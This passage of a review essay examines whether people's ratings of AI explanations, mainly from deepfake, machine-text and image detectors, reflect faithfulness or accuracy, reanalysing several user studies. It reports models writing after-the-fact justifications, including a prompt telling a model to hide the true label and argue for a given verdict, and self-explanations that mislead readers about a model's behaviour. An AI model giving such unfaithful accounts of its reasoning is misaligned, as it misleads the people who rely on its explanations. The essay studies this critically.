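where C(18,k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 18. This matches their published p-value, so their test was one-sided. A two-sided test, which also counts equally large leads for Qwen, gives 0.031. Both values are below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the lead is probably not luck. Its size is much less certain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for 14 wins in 20 runs from about 48 to 86 per cent.

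Kuckreja and colleagues summarise the result as a preference "70% of the time", but this is the share of images won, not the share of individual choices. If each image went to the source with the most votes, a source could win with four votes out of ten, as long as the other six were split. A source with fourteen wins could therefore have received anywhere from 28 to 82 per cent of the 200 choices.

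Kuckreja and colleagues also report in their supplement that they recruited all ten participants from research groups at their own universities and showed them a few worked examples first. People in such groups may look for different things in an explanation than a moderator or a newspaper reader would.

*REVEAL* reports a less precise result, a preference over prior methods "by 26%". This could mean a lead of 26 percentage points or 26 per cent more wins. If there were no ties, the first would mean 63 wins in every 100 images, and the second about 56.

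People evidently do prefer some explanations of fake images to others. It is harder to say why.

### What the writers of the explanations knew

The winning texts in the DeepfakeJudge study came from a language model arguing for an answer it had been given, not from a detector. For each fake image, annotators who knew the true label marked the flaws, and the model turned their notes into prose. For real photographs there were no notes. Instead, the prompt in the supplement states that the image is real and instructs the model to keep this private and give observations that support a "Real" verdict. The vote is therefore weak evidence about the explanations that a detector would give for its own verdicts.

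GPT-4o-mini wrote these texts, and it did far better with the label and the annotators' notes than without them, when its explanations won on only one image. This mildly supports inferring accuracy from preference, because the notes contained real information about the images and participants may have responded to it.

The difference may have other causes, though. The prompt for fake images asked for four to six sentences and at least four distinct cues, so participants may have been rewarding thoroughness. They may also have been rejecting wrong verdicts. On one of Kuckreja and colleagues' test sets, GPT-4o-mini detected only 22.7 per cent of fakes and Qwen-3-VL-235B detected 55.4 per cent. Unless the researchers gave these models the labels for the user study, many of the losing explanations would have been justifications for calling a fake image real.

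For XPlainVerse, Narang and colleagues compared machine-written and human-written explanations of manipulated images. Ten raters, again from the researchers' own institutions, gave 168 ratings on 30 samples. The table shows the percentage of ratings that favoured each kind of explanation.

| Criterion | Machine-written | Tie | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 60.3 | 7.1 | 32.5 |
| Specificity | 67.3 | 7.8 | 24.9 |
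| Completeness | 64.3 | 9.2 | 26.5 |
| Fewer unsupported claims | 47.3 | 25.5 | 27.2 |
| Overall preference | 61.8 | 8.2 | 30.0 |

Raters preferred the machine-written explanations by about two to one, but the models had more information than the human writers. Both had the fake image and the original photograph, and the models also had the editing instruction and a list of the differences. If one object in a crowded scene had been replaced, this extra information would identify it for the model, while a person would have to find it by comparing the pictures. The result therefore does not show that models detect more than people do.

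The human writers may also have received fewer votes because of their instructions. Narang and colleagues told them to describe only evidence visible in the edited image and not to speculate. A careful writer might find one visible flaw in a well-made edit and report only that. Raters would then find the explanation less specific and less complete, even though everything in it was true.

The machine-written explanations had their smallest lead on "fewer unsupported claims", the criterion closest to factual correctness, where a quarter of the ratings were ties. Excluding ties, the machine-written explanations won 63 per cent of the ratings on this criterion and 73 per cent on specificity. The raters apparently saw a bigger difference in how specific the explanations were than in how well the image supported them.

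Even the 63 per cent reflects the raters' impressions, since nobody counted false claims. The raters were also not very good at seeing the manipulations. In another part of the study, they judged 46.1 per cent of the dataset's fakes to be manipulated, but also 32.7 per cent of the real photographs. Someone who can barely tell an edited image from a photograph will struggle to judge whether an edited object really has unnaturally sharp edges, so an explanation that names the right object may persuade them even if it is wrong about the edges.

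A study of a detector's own explanations would need texts that the detector wrote without being told whether the image was fake. *BusterX++* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector of fake images and videos that could supply such texts. The researchers trained it without example explanations, partly because explanations from strong models can be after-the-fact justifications with little basis in the image. They rewarded correct verdicts and penalised badly formatted or overlong answers. The detector writes its reasoning before its verdict, so the reasoning can influence the verdict.

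However, no part of the reward depended on whether the statements in the reasoning were true, so a correct verdict could still come with a false explanation. On the benchmark that Wen and colleagues built, BusterX++ recognised 76.3 per cent of fake images and 74.8 per cent of fake videos. For the fakes it missed, its explanations gave reasons for calling them real. A preference study should include some of those explanations.

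### What the raters had to judge

In the DeepfakeJudge study, participants had to make a single choice based on faithfulness, groundedness, correctness, clarity and usefulness. Suppose one explanation of the street photograph is accurate but clumsy, and another is well written but wrongly says the shadows conflict. One participant might choose the second because it is clearer, and another because they believe the claim about the shadows, but their recorded answers would be the same.

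Kuckreja and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people consistently saw their explanations as clearer, more accurate and better grounded. The vote could have come out the same way if participants had cared only about clarity. Kuckreja and colleagues also conclude from SIDA's single win that its explanations relied too much on text and too little on the image. That may be true, but participants had no information about how any explanation was produced, so they could not judge this or whether the explanations were faithful. The winning texts also had no detector's verdict to be faithful to.

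The annotators for *Explainable AI-Generated Image Detection RewardBench* had more guidance. They compared explanations of 1,000 images, half of them real, from seven vision-language models acting as detectors. Their rubric had eight items:

- hallucination: whether the explanation contains extraneous details
- details: whether it covers all the important distortions
- logic: whether it forms an argument correctly, "regardless of wrong/right"
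- relevance: whether its points help its argument
- counterargument: whether it answers opposing points
- weighing: whether it weighs the evidence for real and fake correctly
- contradiction: whether it contradicts itself
- insight: whether its arguments are shallow

The first two items require comparing the explanation with the image. Most of the others are about the quality of the argument, and the item on logic explicitly excludes whether the argument is right. Such items are reasonable in a rubric for reasoning, since a detector can be right by luck, but they allow an explanation to win a comparison for reasons that have little to do with whether its statements are true.

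*RewardBench* includes a generated street scene with a no-parking sign that reads "PARKING SKNE OEAROKY". The detector labels the picture a real photograph. Its explanation describes the sign's text as gibberish but suggests that someone altered the sign afterwards. This explanation would do well on several items of the rubric because it mentions the most important distortion and answers the obvious objection to the verdict. It fails on weighing the evidence because it treats a strong sign of a fake as a minor oddity. The rubric does not specify how much a failure on one item should count against successes on the others, so each annotator had to decide.

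Annotators seem to have found some of these decisions difficult. The two annotators who agreed 98.3 per cent of the time when both named a winner agreed on only 68.0 per cent of all 100 pairs, where they could also answer "tie" or "both bad". They must therefore have agreed on only about ten of the roughly 40 pairs where at least one of them did not name a winner.

*RewardBench* suggests that annotators had different thresholds for calling an explanation bad. This matters for accuracy because a user who sees only one explanation needs to know whether it is good enough to believe, not whether it is better than another.

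Preferences also depend on the intended reader. XPlainVerse has a complex and a simple explanation for each fake image. For a picture with an added construction crane, the complex explanation mentions a missing contact shadow, blurred metal beams and overly uniform lighting. The simple one compares the crane to a sticker and says that its base does not touch the ground. Narang and colleagues asked the same raters several questions about such pairs. The table shows the percentages for each answer.

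| Question | Simple | Complex | Both or either | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which do you prefer? | 33.6 | 49.3 | 14.2 | 2.9 |
| Which is more useful for ordinary users? | 46.5 | 38.3 | 13.5 | 1.6 |
| Which is more useful for technical analysis? | 7.5 | 73.9 | 16.9 | 1.6 |
| Which should a system show by default? | 26.8 | 46.1 | 23.3 | 3.7 |

The complex explanation wins easily for technical analysis but loses for ordinary users. The texts and images are the same in both cases, so their accuracy is the same too, and only the imagined reader differs. A developer who reported just one of these rows would be correctly reporting usefulness to that reader, but the result could not also measure which explanation is more accurate.

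This does not show that raters ignore accuracy. The models wrote each simple explanation from the complex one, so the two probably share many errors, and raters would have seen little difference in accuracy between them. The raters were also members of research groups, so they were guessing what ordinary users would find useful.

### Preferred explanations and correct verdicts

*RewardBench* reports both Elo ratings for the explanations and the detection accuracy of the models that wrote them. The next table shows the two side by side. Its last column comes from a smaller experiment in which annotators compared each model's explanations with human-written ones.

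| Model | Elo rating | Comparisons won (%) | Accuracy, all images (%) | Accuracy, generated images (%) | Wins–losses against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1836 | 94.3 | 78.9 | 58.2 | 34–2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1702 | 89.6 | 75.5 | 52.4 | 31–7 |
| o3 | 1262 | 52.7 | 88.9 | 78.0 | 9–7 |
| GPT-4o | 941 | 33.1 | 92.3 | 90.4 | 12–14 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 929 | 20.9 | 71.7 | 46.6 | 4–15 |
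| Qwen 2.5 7B | 902 | 21.9 | 52.1 | 5.6 | 3–24 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 828 | 18.3 | 56.8 | 15.4 | 3–23 |

The rank correlation between Elo rating and accuracy can be calculated from these figures with the usual formula,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. Over all seven models, Σd² is 20 and ρ is about 0.64. This positive correlation exists mainly because the four proprietary models, from Google and OpenAI, beat the three small open ones on both measures. Among the four proprietary models alone, Σd² is 18 and ρ is −0.8. GPT-4o was the most accurate of the four and had the lowest Elo rating. The result is the same if only the generated images count.

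With only four models, a random ordering would produce a correlation of −0.8 or lower one time in six, so the correlation is no evidence that better-liked explanations generally come from worse detectors. It does show that a worse detector can produce better-liked explanations. A developer who chose a detector by its Elo rating would pick Gemini 2.5 Pro, which missed 42 per cent of the generated images, over GPT-4o, which missed 10 per cent.

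Gemini 2.5 Pro took part in 859 comparisons that had a winner, and its verdicts were wrong for 21.1 per cent of images. If its mistakes were spread evenly over those comparisons, about 181 of them involved a wrong verdict. It lost only 49 comparisons in total, so annotators must have preferred its explanation about 130 times or more when its verdict was wrong. In some of these cases the competing verdict would also have been wrong, because the small models called most generated images real.

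These results concern the models' verdicts, not whether their explanations are true. The annotators were told to disregard the verdict, and they may have done so. Gemini's explanations may also have contained more true statements than GPT-4o's. A detector can recognise a fake from an overall impression but give poor reasons for its verdict, and annotators would be right to rate its explanation lower. To find out which model's explanations were more accurate, someone would have to check the statements in a sample from each.

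The comparison with human writers raises the same issue. Annotators wrote 100 explanations, and the researchers paired each one with explanations from three randomly chosen models. The ranking used 188 of these 300 comparisons. Human-written explanations won 92 and lost 96, but the result depended heavily on the model. They won only 9 of 74 comparisons with the two Gemini models, and 83 of 114 with the other five.

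*RewardBench* attributes Gemini's success to its explanations being longer and more detailed than the human ones. It concludes that models can be more practical than people for writing explanations in this field, because annotators find detailed ones more appealing. That follows if the goal is to write appealing explanations, but o3's results make the conclusion harder to extend to accuracy. o3 recognised far more of the generated images than either Gemini model, yet its explanations only narrowly beat the human ones, by 9 to 7.

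Raters do better when one explanation has been deliberately made worse. For another part of DeepfakeJudge, Kuckreja and colleagues had a language model write four progressively worse versions of a top-rated explanation, all of about the same length. The worse versions could contain invented details, omissions, vague wording or, at the lowest levels, a wrong verdict. Two experts each compared 100 pairs of explanations and chose the one intended to be better 91 and 95 per cent of the time. Because the lengths were similar, a preference for longer text cannot explain this.

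The intended quality depends on more than accuracy, because the instructions for the worse versions ask for hedged and underconfident language as well as factual errors. In the example of the man who looks straight at the camera, the top-rated version treats his gaze as evidence of manipulation. A version rated 2 out of 5 reports no clear signs of manipulation elsewhere and says the image may be authentic, with just an odd expression or unusual lighting. It gives less support to the correct label, "edited", but arguably better reflects how little a direct gaze proves. A rater who preferred the top version would still count as correct. The experts' scores of 91 and 95 per cent therefore show that they could recognise explanations that were worse in several ways at once, but not how much of this was due to noticing false statements.

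### Where people see flaws for themselves

All these studies ask people to react to someone else's explanation, which may influence what they see in the image. Poletti, Ilyes and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *AI-Generated Images* by asking people for their own explanations. They showed 52 generated images to 100 participants, who clicked on one or two points that seemed to show traces of AI generation and wrote down why. The researchers combined the clicks into a map for each image and compared it with maps from 16 explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, applied to four detectors.

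Poletti and colleagues compared maps using cosine similarity, which here runs from 0 for maps with no overlap to 1 for maps with the same pattern. They treated the method whose map was most similar to the human one as the most understandable. This measures plausibility, as they acknowledge. They did not test faithfulness because, in their view, the papers that introduced the methods had thoroughly established it.

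That assumption is doubtful. Faithfulness depends on the model and the task, so a method that worked on ordinary photographs of objects may not work on a detector of generated images. The study also found that, for the same detector, methods from one family produced similar maps, but SHAP and a method that covers up parts of the image produced maps quite unlike the rest. These methods may measure slightly different properties of the detector, but they cannot all be accurate measures of the same property. Agreement with human clicks is a poor way to choose among them.

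The human maps and the detectors' maps were most similar for images without people. When an image contained a person, participants mostly looked at the person, especially the face and hands. The maps were less similar for images from DALL-E 2, an older generator with more obvious flaws. Poletti and colleagues infer that the detectors don't use the flaws people notice most in such images.

They also made separate maps for each type of reason that participants gave. For clicks that participants explained by nonsensical writing, the highest average similarity with any method and detector was 0.22, compared with 0.47 for all clicks about visual quality together. Some of this gap is probably an artefact, since a map made from a few clicks in one place will rarely resemble a map that covers much of the image. But if the low figure does reflect what the detectors used, they hardly relied on garbled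 lettering, which people readily give as a reason for calling an image fake. A rater could then easily confirm and like an explanation that cited the lettering, even though it was unfaithful.

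## Whether raters can recognise a faithful explanation

Raters usually cannot observe what a detector relied on, but their ratings could still correlate with faithfulness, for example if unfaithful explanations tended to look incoherent. Several studies can test this because they collected ratings and also measured either faithfulness or how well people could predict the model's output.

### Detectors of machine-written text

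The most direct evidence on detectors comes from Schoenegger and colleagues, who applied LIME, SHAP and Anchor to three detectors of machine-written text. The documents were answers to questions, 50 to 150 words long, written by people or by ChatGPT. A RoBERTa model trained on ChatGPT's answers classified 99 per cent of them correctly. The figure was 92 per cent for another RoBERTa model, trained on output from the older GPT-2, and 74 per cent for a cut-down version of DetectGPT.

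One of their two tests of faithfulness was a pointing game. They joined random sentences from human-written and machine-written documents into hybrid documents. If a detector labels a hybrid "machine", it presumably relied on the machine-written sentences, so a faithful explanation should give its highest score to a word from one of them. A method's score is the share of hybrids on which its explanation does this. Anchor does not rank words, so its score on each hybrid is the share of its words that come from sentences that match the detector's label.

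The other test removed the words that an explanation marked as most important, in steps up to a total of 100 words, and recorded how often the verdict changed.

To find out whether the explanations helped people, the researchers ran a forward simulation in four phases:

1. Participants study some documents with the detector's verdicts.
2. They predict its verdicts on new documents.
3. They return to the documents from phase 1, now with explanations, and rate each explanation.
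4. They predict the verdicts on the new documents again.

Each new document had a counterpart in phase 1 with a similar explanation, so participants could apply what they had learned. Each of the 36 participants saw one explanation method applied to one detector. The table gives averages over the three detectors. The removal column gives the result after removing ten words, the most that LIME or Anchor shows, and covers only initially correct verdicts. Ratings run from 1 to 5.

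| Method | Pointing game | Verdicts changed by removal (%) | "I understand why" | "I understand how it works" | "This will help me predict" | Predictions correct, phase 2 | Predictions correct, phase 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.546 | 46.9 | 3.60 | 3.37 | 3.31 | 0.741 | 0.644 |
| SHAP | 0.692 | 50.4 | 3.06 | 2.86 | 2.84 | 0.755 | 0.778 |
| Anchor | 0.589 | 28.3 | 2.57 | 2.48 | 2.51 | 0.694 | 0.699 |
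| Random scores | 0.565 | 51.2 | – | – | – | – | – |

Participants gave LIME the highest ratings on all three statements, but they predicted the detector's output less accurately after seeing LIME's explanations. The paper reports a relative fall of 13 per cent, which is about 10 percentage points. The published figures are consistent with 216 predictions per method, of which LIME users got 160 right before the explanations and 139 after. SHAP users got five more right after the explanations and Anchor users one more, but neither gain was statistically significant.

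A developer who chose a method by these ratings would have picked LIME, which did no better than random scores in the pointing game. LIME also gave very different explanations when the researchers ran it five times on the same document. Agreement between the runs, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.136, compared with 0.695 for SHAP.

The evidence that SHAP is more faithful is weaker than its lead in the pointing game suggests, because it did no better than random scores in the removal test. Removing the words that SHAP ranked highest changed 50.4 per cent of correct verdicts, while removing random words changed 51.2 per cent. Among verdicts that were initially wrong, random removal changed 75.1 per cent, compared with 62.3 per cent for SHAP and 57.3 per cent for LIME. The gaps left by the removed words may have affected the detectors' verdicts. Schoenegger and colleagues note that detectors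 could use missing words as a feature, and that inserting random words into a text made the detectors rate it as more human.

The pointing game avoids gaps, but it assumes that the verdict depended on sentences of the matching class. That assumption is reasonable for a detector with 99 per cent accuracy, but less so for one with 74 per cent. With DetectGPT, SHAP and LIME scored almost the same (0.635 and 0.631), so SHAP's lead comes from the two RoBERTa detectors.

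In the user study, LIME showed ten words while SHAP scored every word, so participants may have liked LIME because it was shorter. No participant saw both methods, so none expressed a preference between them, and those who saw LIME may have been more generous raters. The significance test for LIME's fall (p = 0.006) treats the 216 predictions as independent, although they came from about a dozen people. The fall occurred with all three detectors but was not significant for any one of them.

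Comparing detectors within each explanation method keeps the format the same. With all three methods, participants gave the highest ratings to explanations of the detector trained on GPT-2 output, but after seeing the explanations they predicted that detector's verdicts least accurately. LIME's explanations of it averaged 4.00 on "I understand why", the highest rating in the study. The participants who gave that rating then predicted only 57 per cent of its verdicts correctly, and guessing would get about half right. These groups probably had four people each, so the pattern could be chance, but it does not support the idea that people know when they have understood a detector.

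### Ratings and prediction on other tasks

Schoenegger and colleagues took their design from *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020), which tested explanations of two simpler models. One classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Besides LIME and Anchor, Hase and Bansal tested a method that shows a similar known case (Prototype), one that shows small edits that would reverse the prediction (Decision Boundary), and a combination of all four (Composite). Thirty-two students rated explanations from 1 to 7 on whether they showed "why the system thought what it did". The table shows the average ratings and the change in prediction accuracy, in percentage points, with forward and counterfactual tests combined.

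| Method | Reviews: rating | Reviews: change | Income: rating | Income: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.78 | +0.99 | 5.36 | +11.25 |
| Anchor | 3.86 | +1.71 | 4.99 | +5.01 |
| Prototype | 4.45 | +3.68 | 4.20 | +1.68 |
| Decision Boundary | 3.85 | −1.93 | 4.61 | +5.27 |
| Composite | 4.47 | +3.80 | 5.10 | +0.33 |

Ratings matched the result for LIME on the income data, where it was both the best-liked method and the only one with a statistically significant gain. Composite was the second most popular method on both datasets but had almost no effect on predictions about income. The rank correlation between rating and change is 0.4 for reviews and 0.3 for income, but each change has a margin of error of roughly 9 to 13 points, so the true order of the methods is uncertain.

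Hase and Bansal also checked whether participants who rated an explanation highly were more likely to predict correctly how the model would treat an altered version of the same input. An increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in participants' accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points for reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for income. They found no evidence that ratings predict this accuracy, but note that they have not ruled out a link. A link at the upper end of those ranges would be quite useful to a developer, because at five points per step, an explanation rated 6 would be associated with about 15 points more accuracy than one rated 3.

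Poor predictions by raters do not always mean that the explanation was unfaithful. For a review that called a film "bittersweet", Anchor's rule was that the model would classify reviews containing that word as positive. When the word was changed to "teary", the model's prediction became negative. The rule may have been perfectly accurate, but it did not cover reviews without the word.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* avoids this uncertainty by setting the faithfulness of its explanations in advance. Its 200 participants saw line charts that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. A heatmap marked the part of each line that supposedly decided the class, and it overlapped the true region by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent, depending on the group. Participants practised on 20 charts with feedback, then predicted the class of 20 more. The charts were invented, so participants could not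 rely on ordinary knowledge.

Participants' predictions were less accurate at 70 and 55 per cent overlap than at 100, so large losses of faithfulness did harm their understanding. The comparison between 85 and 100 was inconclusive. But participants' own ratings correlated with their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct, which is when a developer least needs a warning. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis, and it concerns differences between people within a group, not whether people can choose a faithful explanation over an unfaithful one. Some participants also predicted well but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI used, so accurate prediction is an imperfect sign that someone understands a model's reasons.

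### When preference depends on the task

People's preferences can also change with the task they are doing when they state them. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, showed people photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a given share of each meal's nutrients and was right 75 per cent of the time. Its explanations were either photographs of meals it had classed as similar or lists of the ingredients it had recognised.

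In one experiment, 183 participants predicted what the AI would decide. They were right 64 per cent of the time with either kind of explanation, but 62 per cent of them preferred the explanations that showed similar meals. In another experiment, participants saw the AI's recommendation and made the decision about fat themselves. Of the 65 who received explanations, 63 per cent preferred the ingredient lists.

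The explanations in the two experiments were nearly the same, so a preference that reverses between them can hardly measure a fixed property such as faithfulness. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the preference reversed because the two tasks require different amounts of effort. People who have to predict the AI's decision must study the explanation, and they then prefer the one that is easier to use. People who are making their own decision can skim it, and a list of ingredients may look competent to them.

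Participants preferred ingredient lists, but when the AI's recommendation was wrong, they reached the right answer only 48 per cent of the time with ingredient lists, compared with 63 per cent with similar meals. A moderator who reviews a detector's verdicts is in much the same position, since the explanation matters most when the verdict is wrong.

Ratings did agree with performance on whether an explanation was better than none. Participants with explanations trusted the AI more than those who saw only its recommendation (3.56 against 3.17 out of 5) and made more correct decisions (74 against 68 per cent). People may be able to tell that having an explanation helps without being able to tell which explanation is better.

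The researchers invented the AI, so nobody could measure whether its explanations were faithful to a real model. The experiment also counts against relying too heavily on forward simulation, because the difference between the two kinds of explanation appeared only when people made real decisions.

### Ratings beside computed faithfulness scores

The largest comparison of ratings with computed faithfulness covers image classifiers. In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) applied 20 explanation methods to seven classifiers of everyday objects, indoor scenes and monuments. Twenty-four trained raters gave 633,000 ratings on a five-point scale, judging, among other things, whether an explanation was consistent with how they would explain the class themselves and whether it could be trusted.

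For the methods that highlight parts of an image, the researchers measured faithfulness with a combined score similar to comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but altered pixels instead of deleting words. They altered the pixels in four ways, including with black patches and random noise. For the two questions above, the correlations between ratings and faithfulness ranged from −0.05 to 0.11. Most are statistically significant because the sample is very large, but at a correlation of 0.11, one score accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variation in the other.

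Careless rating probably doesn't explain why the ratings tracked faithfulness so weakly. One rater's scores had a rank correlation of about 0.84 with the most common score for the same explanation, although this is somewhat inflated because the most common score includes the rater's own vote. The ratings tracked stability better than faithfulness. They had correlations of −0.25 to −0.33 with a measure of how much an explanation changes when the researchers add noise to the image, so raters tended to trust more stable explanations, even though the questions concerned a single explanation and did not mention stability. Unstable methods may produce speckled heatmaps that people dislike on sight.

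The faithfulness scores may be less dependable than the ratings. Shanklin and colleagues describe measures of this kind by three choices: which altered inputs to compare, how to assess each comparison and how to combine the results. Kazmierczak and colleagues varied only how they altered the pixels, which moved some rank correlations from slightly negative to slightly positive. A measure that differed in the other two choices might agree better with the ratings. The correlations also pool several classifiers and datasets, which could hide a closer relation within any one of them.

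Kazmierczak and colleagues conclude that people cannot judge a model's internal workings, so ratings and faithfulness scores measure different aspects of an explanation. Their data fit that conclusion, but the raters never had to judge faithfulness. An explanation that matches a rater's own reasons can deserve a high score on the first question even if the classifier worked quite differently.

Other work on heatmaps supports this. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* reviews an experiment by Kares and colleagues that compared three heatmap methods using people's own reports, objective tests of understanding and computed measures such as faithfulness. The best method depended on which kind of evaluation was used.

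### Hate speech and highlighted words

Aziz (2026), in *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, a master's thesis, did ask raters about faithfulness. Eight people looked at 100 posts, each of which appeared in four conditions:

- the verdict of a BERT classifier (an older kind of language model) with no written explanation
- an explanation that a GPT model wrote on its own
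- an explanation that the GPT model wrote after learning BERT's verdict
- an explanation that the GPT model wrote with access to SHAP scores for the words

The participants rated plausibility, faithfulness and trustworthiness from 1 to 5, which makes 9,600 ratings in all.

The correlations between rated and measured faithfulness were all below 0.03. However, Aziz measured faithfulness against the words that human annotators had highlighted in HateXplain, which show what people found hateful rather than what a detector used. The null result therefore shows that the explanations raters called faithful were no closer to the annotators' reasons than the others, but it does not establish that raters failed to recognise what BERT relied on.

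That is surprising, because raters can see whether an explanation picks out the abusive words in a post, so overlap with human highlights should be easier to recognise than faithfulness. Perhaps nearly all the GPT explanations mentioned the obvious words, which would leave too little variation for a correlation to appear. Or raters may have responded to how well the text read. Aziz favours the second possibility and concludes that fluency strongly influences credibility. But that conclusion rests on comparing written explanations with a bare verdict, and those differ in much more than fluency.

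Adding SHAP scores raised perceived faithfulness by about 0.17 points. If the scores came from BERT, the text contained some real information about the classifier, and the raters may have been right. They may also have found numbers and word lists convincing. Deciding between these two explanations would require deleting the cited words and rerunning BERT.

The results on trust do not depend on the disputed measure. Raters trusted explanations almost as much when the verdict was wrong, with average trust at 96 to 98 per cent of its level when the verdict was right. If explanations of correct verdicts averaged 4.0, for example, explanations of incorrect ones averaged at least 3.84. There were only eight raters, however, and other groups might well behave differently.

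### Written explanations and reasoning

A free-text explanation can mislead people about a model even if every sentence in it is true. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It answered yes and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is also hard to get there, but it answered no when asked.

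Chen and colleagues turned this into a measurement. For each explanation, a language model wrote related questions, and people judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied for each one. Then

precision = questions where the model gives the implied answer / questions where the explanation implies an answer

On yes/no questions, the precision of explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was about 80 per cent. Explanations written before the answer were not substantially more precise than those written after it, although reasoning that comes first might seem more likely to influence the answer. To check the method, the researchers made a model argue for the answer it had rejected. Precision dropped from 83.4 to 38.2 per cent, so the measure does detect a badly unfaithful explanation.

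Chen and colleagues then compared precision with plausibility, which they define as people's preference for an explanation based on its factual correctness and coherence. The two did not correlate. This is the most direct evidence that people's approval of a written explanation is a poor guide to how the model will behave, but it has two limitations. People often disagreed about what an explanation implied, with a kappa of about 0.50 on the yes/no questions and 0.27 on a second task, and this noise weakens any correlation. People also made their predictions only with the explanation, so the 80 per cent includes whatever they could have guessed without it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) corrects this second problem by comparing predictions made with and without explanations, by both people and language models.

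Newer results are more favourable to the explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* finds that a model's explanation of its own answer helps an observer predict how the model will answer related questions, so such explanations carry some information. This does not show that people can pick out the helpful ones, because a set of explanations can be informative on average even if the most popular ones are no more informative than the rest.

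Some detectors write out their reasoning before the verdict, but readers may not be able to tell from it how the detector reached that verdict. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can follow this kind of reasoning in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*. They measured which steps in a model's reasoning influenced later steps, by checking what happened under altered conditions, and then asked people to identify the influential step. Participants were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. On questions where participants largely agreed, the majority answer was right 42 per cent of the time.

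The 42 per cent figure suggests that people have some ability to recognise how the steps depend on one another. But more than half of the widely agreed answers were wrong, so agreement among raters is a poor guide here as well. The task differs from rating a detector's explanation because it concerns links between steps, not between an image and a verdict. It is still a harder test for anyone defending ratings, because participants had to identify the dependence itself, which raters must be able to do to judge faithfulness.

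### Explanations with no faithfulness, and scores that state it

Raters might at least notice an explanation that has nothing to do with any model. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) had 80 people guess whether old Eurovision songs had come first or last. Participants then saw the predictions of a supposed AI that was right half the time, and half the participants also received an explanation. The researchers wrote each explanation by picking a random line of the lyrics and asking ChatGPT to write as if that line had decided the prediction.

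The participants with these bogus explanations followed the AI's suggestions less often and judged its performance more critically, yet they reported more trust in it. They may have sensed that something was wrong, in which case a questionnaire was a poor way to detect it. They may also have stuck with their own answers because, by chance, they had done better than the other group before seeing any predictions (70 against 63 per cent correct). Only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire, so the difference in reported trust is uncertain.

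Developers could also measure faithfulness and tell people the result. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Han, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2023), 22 computer science students and 22 doctors decided whether to recommend image classifiers. Each explanation consisted of a heatmap, which marked either the relevant part of the image or an irrelevant part, and a faithfulness score. The researchers had invented the scores and set them either very low (such as 0.05) or very high (such as 0.95). Participants answered on a scale from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend).

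When doctors judged classifiers of chest X-rays, a heatmap on the medically relevant area raised their trust by 1.81 points if the faithfulness score was high and by 1.11 if it was low. Raising the faithfulness score increased trust less, by 0.82 points when the heatmap was on the relevant area and by 0.11 when it was not, and neither increase was significant after correction for the number of tests. One doctor wrote that the heatmap was "more important than any F value stats".

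This is an understandable mistake. A very low faithfulness score means that the heatmap does not describe what the classifier did, so whether the heatmap is in the right place is no reason to recommend or reject the classifier. The doctors did not have to recognise faithfulness themselves, because the researchers had given them the score, but they still relied mainly on whether the explanation agreed with their own knowledge.

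Han and colleagues conclude that laypeople, unlike experts, base their trust on faithfulness. The evidence is thin, as only one of the four relevant comparisons was significant. In that comparison, doctors with no training on butterflies judged classifiers that distinguish males from females. Students looking at X-rays hardly responded to the faithfulness score, with changes of 0.32 and 0.09 points. Publishing a faithfulness score beside each explanation may therefore help less than hoped, particularly with fact-checkers, forensic analysts and others who already have firm ideas about what makes a good reason.

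## Whether raters notice a factually wrong explanation

Raters cannot see what a detector relied on, but they can often check its explanation against the input, so a false statement should lower their ratings. Researchers can test this by using a language model to generate one argument for the correct conclusion and one for a conclusion they know is wrong, then comparing the ratings.

A low rating for the wrong argument would not prove that raters had found a false statement, because every statement in such an argument can be true. The raters may have noticed a weak inference or just disagreed with the conclusion.

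### Explanations for the right and the wrong answer

An early experiment of this kind used GPT-3, a 2020 language model that newer models have since surpassed. In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) took 100 tweets from HateXplain, half of which its annotators had labelled hateful and half normal, by majority vote. GPT-3 wrote two explanations for each tweet, one for why it was hateful and one for why it was not.

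The researchers recruited 2,400 people in the United States through two crowdwork platforms. Some rated how hateful the tweets were without an explanation, while others read an explanation first and rated both the tweet and the explanation. All ratings ran from 1 to 5, and three people answered each item. The table gives the averages for explanations that GPT-3 wrote when asked directly why a tweet was or was not hateful.

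| Tweet's label | Explanation argues that it is | Persuasiveness | Soundness | Judged hatefulness, no explanation | Judged hatefulness, after explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not hateful | not hateful (right) | 3.03 | 3.14 | 3.16 | 2.73 |
| not hateful | hateful (wrong) | 3.37 | 3.49 | 3.16 | 3.64 |
| hateful | hateful (right) | 3.60 | 3.70 | 3.96 | 3.94 |
| hateful | not hateful (wrong) | 2.33 | 2.35 | 3.96 | 3.57 |

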